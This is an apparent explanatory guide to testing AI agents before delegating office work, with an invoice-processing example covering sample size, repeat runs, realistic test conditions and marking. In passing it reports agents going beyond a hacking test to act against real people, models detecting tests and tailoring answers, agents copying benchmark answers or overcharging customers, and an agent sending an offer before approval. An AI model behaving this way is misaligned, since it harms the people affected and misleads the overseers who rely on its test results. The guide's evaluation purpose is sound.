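| 20 | 3 | 60 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
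| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.7, running all 60 tasks five times lowers the standard error by half a point. Adding 240 new tasks instead would more than halve it. A tester who treats 300 runs of 60 tasks as 300 separate tasks will report a standard error of 1.7 points, which is correct only if all 300 tasks are different. One of the formulas that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend contains this error, although they explain the two sources of variance correctly elsewhere.

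The paper also gives an example in which 100 tasks with 4 runs each have a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. The example assumes that the variance between tasks (σ_b²) is five times the variance between runs of the same task (σ_w²). This implies a correlation of 0.83, which is higher than any of the paper's measured correlations. The advice hardly depends on this assumption, since the standard error would still be 61% lower at the lowest measured correlation.

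The comparison counts only runs, but a new task also takes time to prepare. If preparing a task takes time c₁ and running and marking it once takes time c₂, the best number of runs per task is √((c₁/c₂) × (σ_w²/σ_b²)). Suppose the clerks need 40 minutes to prepare a query and 10 minutes to mark a reply. At a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives 1.3, so one run is about right. At 0.3, it gives about 3.

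The intraclass correlation is less useful for measuring an agent's reliability, which is the main use Mustahsan and colleagues propose for it. They argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation rises too. On GAIA's hardest questions, GPT-4o succeeded 6.6% of the time and GPT-5 44.2%, and the correlation doubled from 0.304 to 0.629. They interpret this as a dramatic improvement in consistency, but their figures imply that the run-to-run variance also doubled, from about 0.044 to 0.094. GPT-4o's results were fairly steady because it nearly always failed. The correlation rose because GPT-5 could solve some of the questions and not others, so success rates varied more between questions.

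### When repeats are worth the trouble

Only repeated runs can show whether an agent gets the same result on a task each time. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) traces this measure to τ-bench. A more optimistic measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task m times, counts the successes c, and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. This share is C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. The overall pass^k is the average across all tasks. If the invoice agent succeeds on four of five runs of a query, there are ten ways to choose three of those runs, and four of them contain only successes, so its pass^3 on that query is 40%. Cubing the observed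 success rate would give 51%. That method overestimates pass^3 on average because it treats the observed rate as exact.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 coding-agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One configuration succeeded on 34.4% of single attempts. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved fewer than 1% of them on all five attempts. The agent could therefore solve some tasks reliably, but its results on many others depended on chance.

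Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is meant to remove randomness from its choice of words, did not make the results repeatable. In one case, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, or fragments of text. Then the model wrote in one run that it would search for a piece of code, and in the other that it would check the source code. The two runs went on to use different searches, and only the second solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the remaining randomness to how servers do the arithmetic, which a buyer generally can't control.

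Office tasks show similar gaps. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test on planning and optimization problems, ran one agent three times on 107 tasks. The agent solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 on all three runs. In an expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Doubao scored 0.10 on every run. Claude Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen did not reproduce its score on other runs.

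The number of failures the invoice firm sees in a year depends on the single-run failure rate, not pass^k, because each supplier's query normally gets one reply. Repeated runs show which failures are consistent enough for the firm to send similar queries to a clerk.

Repeats are also worthwhile when the firm has run out of tasks, or when a single failure would be serious. The agent handled three of the five bank-detail requests correctly. Ten more runs of those three would show whether it reliably phones the supplier or merely happened to do so. Because those runs would not test how it handles other requests, the firm should also draw more of the 240 in its archive.

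### One task is a weak guide to another

Psychologists met the same problem in testing people. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats a score as one sample from all the scores a person might have received with other tasks, examiners or occasions. It estimates how much each of these contributes to the variation in scores, so that a tester knows which to increase. If only the tasks varied, the reliability of a ranking of people would be

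σ_p²/(σ_p² + σ_pt²/n).

Here σ_p² is the variance of people's overall ability, n is the number of tasks, and σ_pt² measures how much people's relative standing changes from task to task. When σ_pt² is large, scores on a short test depend mostly on who happened to get tasks that suited them.

Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, applied this method to schoolchildren and military personnel. The children did practical tasks, such as finding out which paper towel absorbed the most water or what electrical parts were inside a closed box. Marines and sailors did hands-on tests of their jobs. Trained examiners judged these complex performances consistently, although many people had worried that they would disagree. The main source of error was the choice of tasks. Someone who did well on one task often did poorly on the next, so a dependable score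 required many tasks.

*Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a later re-analysis by Shavelson and other colleagues, qualified this. Children had usually attempted each task only once, so some of the apparent difference between tasks could have come from the same child doing the same task differently on another day. The researchers found that both effects were substantial. The same distinction, between σ_b² and σ_w², is much easier to measure in an agent, because an agent can repeat a task without remembering it.

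*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, a Stanford-led study from October 2026, applied generalizability theory to agents. Its main analysis covered 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for the models inside them. The ranges differ because of how the study treated any advantage a model gets from its scaffold. For complete systems, it counted that advantage as part of what the test should measure, because it matters to a buyer choosing between finished products, but it counted the same advantage as error when ranking models in general.

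More tasks can't remove that error, because they only retest the same combinations of model and scaffold. By the study's calculation, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. To rank models more reliably, a tester would need to try them in more scaffolds. The invoice firm avoids the problem by testing the product it intends to buy in the scaffold it will use.

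A small sample may not be enough for the firm, despite the high figures for complete systems. Those figures come from leaderboards that include both strong and weak systems, and they concern only rankings, whereas the firm needs failure rates to decide whether to delegate. In the study, absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

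A firm choosing between two agents should give both the same queries. If each had its own sample, one might do better only because it received fewer disputes. Using the same queries also lets the firm ignore those that both agents get right or both get wrong, and look at the ones where they differ.

Suppose a second agent attempts the invoice firm's 60 tasks and succeeds on 46, compared with 51 for the first. Both succeed on 43 tasks and both fail on 6. The first agent alone succeeds on 8, and the second alone on 3. If the two were equally good, each of these 11 disagreements would be like a coin toss. A split of 8 to 3 or wider, in either direction, would occur about 23% of the time, so the firm has only weak evidence that the first agent is better. This calculation is an exact form of McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for comparing agents.

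The firm could not have worked this out from the totals alone. The scores would also have been 51 and 46 if the first agent had succeeded on every task the second did and on five more, but a split of 5 to 0 would occur by chance only about 6% of the time. Since the sample overrepresents disputes, the firm should also calculate the difference within each stratum and weight it by that stratum's share of the actual work. An agent that does better on disputes but worse on price checks could have the higher raw score and still fail more often on the actual work.

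Repeated runs can be much more valuable for comparing two agents on the same tasks than for estimating one agent's failure rate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that models of similar overall ability tend to find the same questions hard. Much of the variation between tasks therefore cancels out when the tester subtracts one model's score from the other's. Most of the remaining variation is between runs, and averaging over several runs can reduce it.

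Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. For two models that each answer about half of the questions correctly, the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 percentage points if the tester runs each question once and doesn't pair the models' results by question. Pairing the results reduces it to about 8 points, and so does averaging over many runs without pairing. Doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

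The benefit will probably be smaller for agents with very different scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without improving its overall score. Two such agents would disagree on more tasks, and averaging over runs would not remove those differences. The firm can check by running both agents three times on a few dozen queries. If the disagreements mostly change from run to run, more runs will help. If they stay the same, the firm needs more queries.

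Repeating the same queries also can't show the firm whether the better agent would still be better on other queries. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified typically takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Those figures account only for run-to-run variation on the same 500 tasks. A tester who wants to compare agents on programming tasks in general also has to account for the choice of tasks.

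Before testing, the firm can roughly estimate how large a difference it could detect. Wang's rule of thumb is that, with one run per task, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. At a success rate of 85% on 60 tasks, the standard error is 4.6 points, so two agents would have to differ by about 9 points before the firm could be reasonably confident that one was better. With 240 tasks, a difference of about 4.5 points would be enough.

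## Running the agent under working conditions

A larger sample narrows the margin of error around a failure rate, but only for the conditions of the test. If the invoice agent has cleaner documents, faster systems or more help during the test than it will have at work, even 600 queries will not give the firm an accurate estimate of how often it will fail at work.

### What has to match the job

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, divides delegated work into parts that a buyer can use as a checklist, since any of them can differ between the test and the job. The task comes with constraints, resources and permissions. The model proposes actions and the scaffold carries them out. The workspace contains the files, records, messages and other people the agent deals with.

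| Condition | A mismatch the invoice firm might create | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor tests its best model and later supplies a cheaper one | Too favorable |
| Scaffold | The trial version has no connection to the firm's ledger | Too harsh |
| Instructions | A clerk explains each test query, but live queries get one standing instruction | Too favorable |
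| Tools | The test includes a search tool the live agent won't have | Usually too favorable |
| Permissions | The agent can read records but not change them | Hides the most harmful errors |
| Data quality | Clerks have already found the missing attachments | Too favorable |
| Time and cost | The test has no limit, but the live agent gets five minutes a query | Too favorable |
| Colleagues' help | Nobody answers the agent's questions | Too harsh on an agent that rightly asks |

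Some of these errors push in opposite directions, but the firm has no reason to expect them to cancel out.

The test account should have exactly the rights the firm plans to grant the agent. If the account is read-only, the test won't reveal that the agent would have overwritten a supplier's account number. If it has administrator access, the agent might complete queries that it would have to pass to a colleague at work.

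Records can also be unrealistically good if they include later corrections. If the firm runs a query from March against today's ledger, the agent may find that a clerk has already applied the credit note or linked the missing purchase order. The firm has to restore the ledger to its state when the query arrived, and every tool the agent uses must read from that version.

When a purchase order is missing, a good response from the agent may be to ask the right colleague. In the test, a clerk can play that colleague, working from a fact sheet written beforehand and answering only what the agent asks. A clerk who volunteers that the supplier changed its name last year is doing part of the agent's job. The firm should also count the agent's questions, since each one will take staff time in live work.

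### How much the configuration changes

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, published in October 2026, measured how much such choices matter on four tasks from astronomy and genomics. In three of them, the coding agent had to find a published specialist model and write code to run it correctly. The fourth was a set of multiple-choice questions on which the specialist model did worse than the agent's own language model, so the agent should have ignored it.

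The researchers varied five parts of the set-up. The extra information given to the agent ranged from none to a full recipe for the task. The agent either wrote out its reasoning or didn't, and either kept that reasoning for later steps or discarded it. The instruction to check its answer had four degrees of firmness. The agent had 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and it used a small, medium or large model from the Qwen3.5 family. These options combine into 432 configurations for each task, and the agent ran each one five times, for 8,640 runs in all.

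| Task | Runs that finished | Configurations that finished on some runs but not others |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating galaxies' redshift from images | 76.3% | 40.3% |
| Answering astronomy questions | 95.3% | 18.1% |
| Finding promoter regions in DNA | 89.3% | 36.1% |
| Predicting how RNA folds | 61.7% | 72.0% |

The overall figure of 42% is the average of the last column. The agent finished a task if it submitted any answer before time ran out, even a poor one. On the redshift task, more than half of the submitted answers failed to beat a trivial method by a set margin.

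Scores also varied between runs of the same configuration. Among runs that cleared that margin on the three tasks where the specialist was better, this variation accounted for 53.9% of the variance, and differences between configurations explained the other 46.1%. By the standard formula for averaged measurements, five runs would raise the reliability of a configuration's score from 0.46 to about 0.81, which fits the researchers' conclusion that comparing configurations takes about five runs. That advice applies to comparing configurations on the same task, not to estimating a failure rate across a whole job.

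Information had the largest effect on all three tasks. The gap between its best and worst levels was 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical variation between runs, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 times for the choice of model and at most 0.3 times for the time limit. This ranking partly reflects the ranges the researchers chose, since information ranged from nothing to a recipe while the models all came from one family. With Claude Sonnet 5 in place of Qwen, the time limit mattered most. A clerk who writes out the steps for each test query is giving the agent the kind of help that most improved the Qwen agents' results, and the agent won't have that help in live work.

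The settings also affected one another. With more time, the agent finished more often with all three Qwen models, but its average score rose only with the large model and fell with the other two. The researchers suggest that a weaker model may use the extra minutes to pursue an unproductive approach until it has something to submit. A buyer therefore has to test the combination of settings that the agent will use at work, because the effect of each mismatch can't be measured separately and subtracted from the result.

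An extra tool can evidently make an agent less accurate. On the astronomy questions, the large model alone would have been right 96.7% of the time, but 99.8% of the agent's runs used the weaker specialist, and average accuracy was 68.5%. Firmer instructions to check the answer hardly changed what the agent did, and about three quarters of runs checked only the answer's format. When the researchers supplied a tool that scored the answer, comparisons with reference results roughly tripled. No office has a tool that already contains the right answer, but the invoice firm could build in a weaker check, such as comparing the amount in a reply with the ledger.

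### Copies, replays and live cases

A firm can run its test in a copy of the workplace, on recordings of past cases, or on live cases. A copy includes a duplicate mailbox, ledger and document store that the agent can change without affecting the originals. The agent sees the consequences of its own actions, and the firm can reset the copy and run the same query again. The firm can also plant rare events, such as a fraudulent change of bank details in the middle of a dispute.

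A test copy of the workplace takes work to build, and it can't show how the agent handles anything the firm leaves out. People are the hardest part to copy. A clerk can play the supplier, or a language model can, just as the benchmark CoworkerBench simulates colleagues. But simulated customers can distort results, as they did in the τ-bench experiment that Caban cites.

Replaying past cases is cheaper. The agent receives the same query and records the clerk had, and writes its own reply. This works well for most price and status checks, which need a lookup and one email. It stops working once the agent does something the clerk didn't do. Xu and colleagues point out that both the agent's actions and outside events change the workspace, whereas an archive contains only the events that followed the clerk's actions.

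Suppose that in a dispute last May a clerk asked the supplier for a signed delivery note, and the supplier sent one showing a shortfall. An agent tested on the same case asks the warehouse instead. That may be the better idea, but the archive contains no answer from the warehouse. The tester can stop there, which counts a promising approach as a failure, or give the agent the supplier's delivery note, which it never requested.

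One way round this is to test each step separately. The tester shows the agent the real correspondence that came before the clerk's second email, has it write that email, and then does the same for the third. Williams and colleagues used a similar method with old ChatGPT conversations. But the agent then always continues from a competent clerk's work, never from its own earlier mistake. If it gets each of four steps right 90% of the time, it will score 90% on this test. It would complete only about 66% of whole cases if its errors were independent and it could not recover from them.

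Live cases have current records, real interruptions and real supplier behavior, and the ledger can't already contain the answer. However, the firm can't rerun them under identical conditions, and rare types arrive slowly. At 240 a year, bank-detail requests would average fewer than five a week. In shadow running, clerks still do the work and nobody uses the agent's output. Suppliers never receive the agent's questions, so longer cases lack their reactions, as in a replay. The firm can see those reactions only once the agent's messages go out, when its mistakes can reach suppliers too.

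### Preventing real side effects

Even a test run by specialists can cause harm outside it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the aftermath of one such incident. The institute had given agents internet access during a test of hacking ability, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet controls, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered the design of its tests. By October 2026, it was able to resume most of the paused tests.

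An invoice agent has a much tamer job, but it can still email a thousand suppliers or change where a payment goes. Telling it not to send anything is weak protection. Gibson (2026), in *Before an AI agent gets authority, make it pass a failure test*, reports that Pierre Le Roux, head of the company MOYO, advises putting controls in the system that carries out the action. For example, the system that releases payments should check the limit and the approval itself rather than rely on the agent to follow a written rule.

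For its test, the firm can route all outgoing mail to a private mailbox and remove the connection to the bank. The agent should have passwords that work only in the copy, and the network should block every address the test doesn't need. A clerk should watch the first runs and know how to stop them. Before the agent starts, a clerk should check the barriers by sending an email from the test account to a colleague's ordinary address and confirming that it never arrives.

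These barriers can spoil the test if they are too obvious. If the mail tool returns an error every time, the agent may retry, look for another way to send the message or give up, none of which shows how it would behave when mail works. A better substitute saves the message and returns the normal confirmation. The payment tool can likewise record a payment in the copied ledger without moving any money.

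### What people can do and what they usually do

A realistic workplace doesn't make a test fully realistic, because everyone involved knows it is a test. Personnel psychologists have studied this problem since 1988, when Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli published a study of maximum and typical performance. Cronbach had earlier said that tests of typical performance investigate "not what the person can do but what he does." Klehe and Anderson define both terms in *Working Hard and Working Smart*. In a test of maximum performance, people know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and work briefly enough to stay focused. Typical performance is their average over a long period in which they are largely unaware of being evaluated and haven't been told to do their best.

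*Predicting Top Performance* (Xu, 2010) summarizes the 1988 study of two groups of supermarket cashiers, 635 and 735 people from 12 chains, some newly hired and others established in the job. The researchers compared the cashiers' results on a job sample test with four weeks of ordinary work at the till. The correlations in the two groups were 0.14 and 0.32 for speed, and 0.11 and 0.17 for accuracy.

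These correlations are low for a test that closely copied the job, especially as Xu notes that both measures were highly reliable. If speeds follow a bell curve, the faster of two cashiers in the test would also be faster in daily work about 54% of the time at a correlation of 0.14 and 60% at 0.32. But the cashier study is at the low end of the evidence. A later meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance*, estimated the average correlation at 0.42 and found that it depended on task complexity, the performance measure and the setting.

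The usual explanation is that a short, supervised test makes almost everyone try harder, so differences in performance come mostly from ability. In Klehe and Anderson's experiment, 138 students spent an hour and a half looking up product prices on two retailers' websites, a job dull enough that eight others left early. When the participants knew they were being evaluated, they tried harder, and their performance was more closely related to skill and less closely to effort.

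Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, found a similar pattern among business students who rated one another's teamwork. Ability predicted both typical and maximum performance, while motivation predicted only typical performance. They also cite earlier suggestions that the mismatch between the two helps explain why hiring tests predict job performance only modestly. The size of the gap remains uncertain, and they quote Sackett's complaint that few studies had measured both kinds in the same way, at the same time and with equal reliability.

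### Maximum performance in an agent trial

None of this evidence shows that an agent tries harder under supervision, as a cashier might, but the vendor's staff may. They want the sale, and during a two-week trial they can assign an engineer to read every failed query and rewrite the agent's instructions overnight. This may improve the product, but the firm will be testing the product and the engineer together. If the engineer leaves after the sale, errors caused by later changes to the firm's forms or contracts will go uncorrected.

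The vendor can also use more computing effort during the trial. Kelly and colleagues showed how far a model's consistency can fall at a lower effort setting. A scaffold can also make several attempts and submit the best one. The invoice agent succeeded on 60% of contract disputes. With three independent attempts at each dispute and a scaffold that always picked out a good answer, the success rate would rise to about 94%. Real gains would be smaller, because attempts at the same query tend to fail together and no checker is perfect. A vendor that absorbs the computing bill during the trial may drop the extra attempts once it has to make a profit on each query.

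The firm can ask for the exact model, settings and spending limit that the contract will cover, and record them with each run. Its clerks should run the test from an ordinary customer account. If the vendor changes anything partway through, the firm should restart with fresh queries, since the vendor may have tailored the change to the old ones.

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect.

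How recognizing a test affects an agent's performance on ordinary tests of competence is unknown. The findings mainly concern safety, where a model may have learned that examiners prefer certain behavior, whereas an invoice query has the same correct amount whether or not it is a test. Recognition could make the agent more or less careful. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring whether models recognize tests, notes that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. An agent in a copied ledger might then skip the phone call about a new account number. Recognition also doesn't necessarily change behavior. In experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that a model's ability to detect a test can differ substantially from its tendency to behave differently because of it.

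The firm can at least remove obvious clues that this is a test, such as a mailbox called "agent-test" or a supplier called "Supplier A". It could also run 30 queries with and without such clues and compare the results in pairs. At least six pairs would have to differ, all in the same direction, before chance became an unlikely explanation, so this would detect only a large effect. A model might also recognize both versions as tests.

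### Three awkward conditions for the invoice agent

Of the firm's everyday problems, missing attachments are the easiest to leave out of the test by accident, because a clerk who obtained an attachment later will often have filed it with the original email. Suppose that 10% of price checks arrive without the invoice, but all the archived copies include it. If the agent fails on 5% of complete queries, the firm would expect 300 failures a year among 6,000 price checks. If the agent fails on 35% of the incomplete ones, the true rate is 8%, or 480 failures. The firm should check when each attachment arrived and remove any that came after the query.

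Whoever designs the test also has to decide what the agent should do when something is missing. Le Roux recommends testing the agent with missing records, contradictory instructions, duplicate requests and unavailable systems, and argues that a safe refusal or a prompt handover may be better than finishing the task. An agent that asks for a missing invoice should therefore get a reply from whoever plays the supplier. If it hands the query to a clerk, the test should confirm that the message reaches an inbox someone reads.

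The second problem is a pair of suppliers with similar names, Northgate Tools and Northgate Tooling. If the firm copies only the records that its 60 queries need, the test ledger may contain just one of them, so the agent can't choose the wrong one. The copy needs the full list of suppliers, including closed accounts. If the firm replaces supplier names with false ones, the false names for these two should be just as similar.

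Finally, the accounting system is slow at the end of the month. Suppose a dispute takes eight lookups. In a test copy that answers in one second, the agent spends eight seconds waiting. If the live system takes 40 seconds per lookup, the waiting alone takes 320 seconds, which exceeds a five-minute limit. The agent might then hand the dispute to a clerk, or answer from the supplier's email without checking the contract.

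Slow systems can also corrupt records. If the connection times out while the agent is entering a credit note, it may be unclear whether the entry went through, and a second attempt could credit the supplier twice. The firm can reproduce this by having the copied system save the entry but return no confirmation, then counting the entries in the ledger. Because this case is invented, it belongs in the separate set of hard cases. Ordinary delays belong in the main test. If the accounting system logs its response times, the firm can draw the delays for its 60 queries at random from a full year of that log.

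## Marking the work

Once the agent has answered the firm's 60 queries, someone has to decide which answers meet the standard. If the marking is wrong, the failure rate will be wrong too, however carefully the firm chose and ran the tasks. There are four common ways to mark, two of which involve a rubric or an AI judge. A rubric is a written list of what a good answer must contain, usually with points, and an AI judge is a language model that marks the agent's work.

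| Method | What it costs | What it tends to miss | How to measure its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check of the final state | Time to write it, then almost nothing per run | Anything the records don't show, such as a promise in an email | Try it on results known to be good and bad |
| Expert with a rubric | Expert time on every answer | Faults that careful reading can't reveal | Have two experts mark the same answers separately |
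| Blind comparison with a person's work | A human answer for every task, and time to read both | Whether either answer is good enough | Show some pairs again in reverse order |
| AI judge | Time to write and test its instructions, then little per run | Errors that it considers acceptable | Compare it with experts who haven't seen its verdicts |

A test can combine automatic and human marking. Software can mark a price check by comparing the amount in the agent's reply with the ledger, but someone has to read what the agent wrote about a contract dispute.

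### Checking the final state

An automatic check compares the records after a run with what they should contain. It applies the same standard to every run, but that standard can be far too low. *Merged, Not Measured*, a September 2026 study, examined changes that coding agents had made to speed up software, all of them accepted by the projects. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them showed nothing about the change. The invoice firm can look for this fault by running each check on the ledger as it stood before the agent started. If a query requires a correction, the check should fail then.

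A check can also be too strict and reject good work. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this happens in software benchmarks because programmers wrote the tests to validate one particular change, not every good solution. The firm would make the same mistake if it required a credit note to match the clerk's exact wording.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much the tests in SWE-bench Verified leave out. PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a program, and merging one into "main" makes it part of the official version. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes to merge, from three open-source projects. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. For the main analysis, METR gave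 them only changes that had passed the automatic tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%, though they rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their scores on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

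METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated tools. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations have since replaced. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, an index of its informal research updates, listed no newer comparison.

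Expert approval doesn't prove that work is good either. *Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 accepted changes that were meant to improve speed. Of these, 18 delivered the improvement and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 changes by agents and 5,044 by people after they were merged into the same projects. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes.

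### What the log shows

Suppose a supplier asks to change its bank details, and the agent enters the new account number without phoning to confirm it. If the request was genuine, the supplier's record is now correct, so a check of the final state will pass. Only the log of the agent's instructions, actions and output will show that the agent never made the call.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, May 2026) collects many cases in which a pass or fail hid something important. Some agents reached the right answers by shortcuts. Web-browsing agents found a benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers, and coding agents looked up later versions of a program in which someone had already fixed the fault. An invoice agent could similarly copy the clerk's reply if it were still in the test mailbox, but in live work there would be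 no reply to copy.

Other agents failed for reasons unrelated to their ability. Errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some evaluations. In one cybersecurity test, researchers raised an agent's performance by 10% by installing missing software packages. Some agents also broke rules or did damage along the way, for example by refunding or charging customers more than twice the correct amount.

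Kirgis and colleagues then examined the logs of 13 agents on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They judged 25 of the tasks faulty: nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. On average, the agents passed 20.8% of the full set on all five attempts, compared with 40.0% of the 25 sound tasks.

The increase comes partly from how the researchers searched for faults. They started with tasks that agents almost never passed and looked for faults only in failed runs, so removing the faulty tasks was almost certain to raise the scores. They did not look for tasks that agents passed too easily, such as those that Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent had passed.

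The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, a simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Both models are old, but a firm whose suppliers argue about late payments should look for the same weakness in a new model.

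Kirgis and colleagues defend log analysis against the objection that only results matter, so an agent that finds a shortcut deserves its pass. They reply that a test is supposed to predict later performance, and a shortcut may not exist outside the test. Another objection is that long logs require AI judges, which also make mistakes. The researchers argue that looking for one kind of behavior in a log is much easier than doing the task, but their judges made many mistakes. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 12 others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged 9.

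False alarms like these matter less when the firm is looking for a rare, serious error, because a clerk can read every log the judge flags. With only 60 runs, the clerks could skip the judge and read the logs of all nine failures, all five bank-detail requests and a random selection of the rest.

### Experts and how often they agree

Expert marking takes a lot of time. For FrontierCode, a benchmark of whether agents' code is fit to merge, maintainers wrote rubrics for their own projects, an effort that Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* puts at 40 hours per task. Checking also takes time once agents are at work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that after the firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. The invoice firm's clerks need about 10 minutes to mark a reply, so marking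 all 60 would take one clerk about 10 hours.

A second clerk would double the cost but show how much the result depends on who does the marking. Suppose two clerks mark the 60 replies separately:

| | Second clerk passes | Second clerk fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clerk passes | 48 | 3 | 51 |
| First clerk fails | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 51 | 9 | 60 |

The two clerks agree on 54 of the 60 replies, or 90%. But most replies are good, so the clerks would often agree even if they marked at random. If each clerk passed a random 85% of replies without reading them, both would pass a reply 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85) and both would fail it 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15), so they would agree 74.5% of the time by chance.

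Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two clerks, kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.61. Kappa is 1 if two markers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. A clerk who passed every reply would agree with the first clerk 85% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.

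Kappa depends on how common failures are. If each clerk had failed half of the replies, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa also doesn't show which clerk is right, or whether both are making the same mistake. The table is often more useful. It shows that the second clerk passed three of the nine replies that the first clerk failed, or a third of the apparent failures. The clerks should discuss those replies, rewrite the unclear parts of the rubric, and measure their agreement again on new replies.

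With blind comparison, the method behind GDPval, the firm doesn't have to define a good answer. It already has a clerk's reply to each archived query, so a marker could read that reply beside the agent's, with names and signatures removed, and choose the better one. But if both replies quote the wrong balance, the marker still picks one of them. The firm could instead do as METR did, mixing the clerks' old replies with the agent's and marking each against the same standard. If the marker fails a third of the clerks' replies, either the marker is too strict or the staff make more mistakes than the firm realized. A second marker can help the firm find out which.

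### CoworkerBench and its AI judge

An AI judge can mark thousands of replies in the time a clerk takes to mark a few dozen. In *CoworkerBench*, published in November 2026, Barres, Mekala and colleagues describe in detail how they checked such a judge. Their benchmark puts an agent in a job at a simulated organization for one working day. The agent starts with a name, a position and a folder of company documents, and it has email, chat and a calendar. Other language models play its colleagues, who have their own roles, authority and goals.

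The 100 tasks cover 60 occupations and involve 482 colleagues. The judge marks 566 checks, each on one thing that the agent must or must not do, and the agent passes a task only if it passes every check for that task. The work itself is fairly easy, but it is hard to know whose approval to get, what to keep confidential and when to wait.

In one task, for example, the agent manages a television station's schedule when a network broadcast displaces a local show. It must not offer the show's advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, passed every check on one of three attempts. On the other two, it updated the schedule correctly but made the offer too early. It later tried to withdraw one of the offers, but the mark stayed the same because the email had already reached the advertiser.

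Simulated colleagues who act unpredictably could make the test unfair, so software lets them act only when the agent does something that reaches them or the task's script calls for it. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds, so a slow server can't make it miss a deadline. The researchers discard any run in which a scripted event doesn't happen as written. They also had other models play the colleagues on 30 tasks and found no significant change in the agents' scores, though the sample was too small to rule out differences of several points.

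AI agents drafted 3,354 tasks. An automatic filter passed 510, and researchers revised the most promising and kept 100. At least one of four trial models had failed each of these, so the scores probably understate how well agents would do on ordinary office work. The researchers then validated the tasks in several ways:

- For each task, they produced one correct workday, which had to pass every check, and about seven deliberately wrong ones, 690 in all, which had to fail the checks written for them.
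- Outside reviewers considered the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews. A separate quality-control team rated the checks, and 501 of its 562 ratings were "fair".
- Fifty-four professionals did the jobs themselves, over 254 workdays on 36 tasks, and gave them an average of 3.8 out of 5 for realism.

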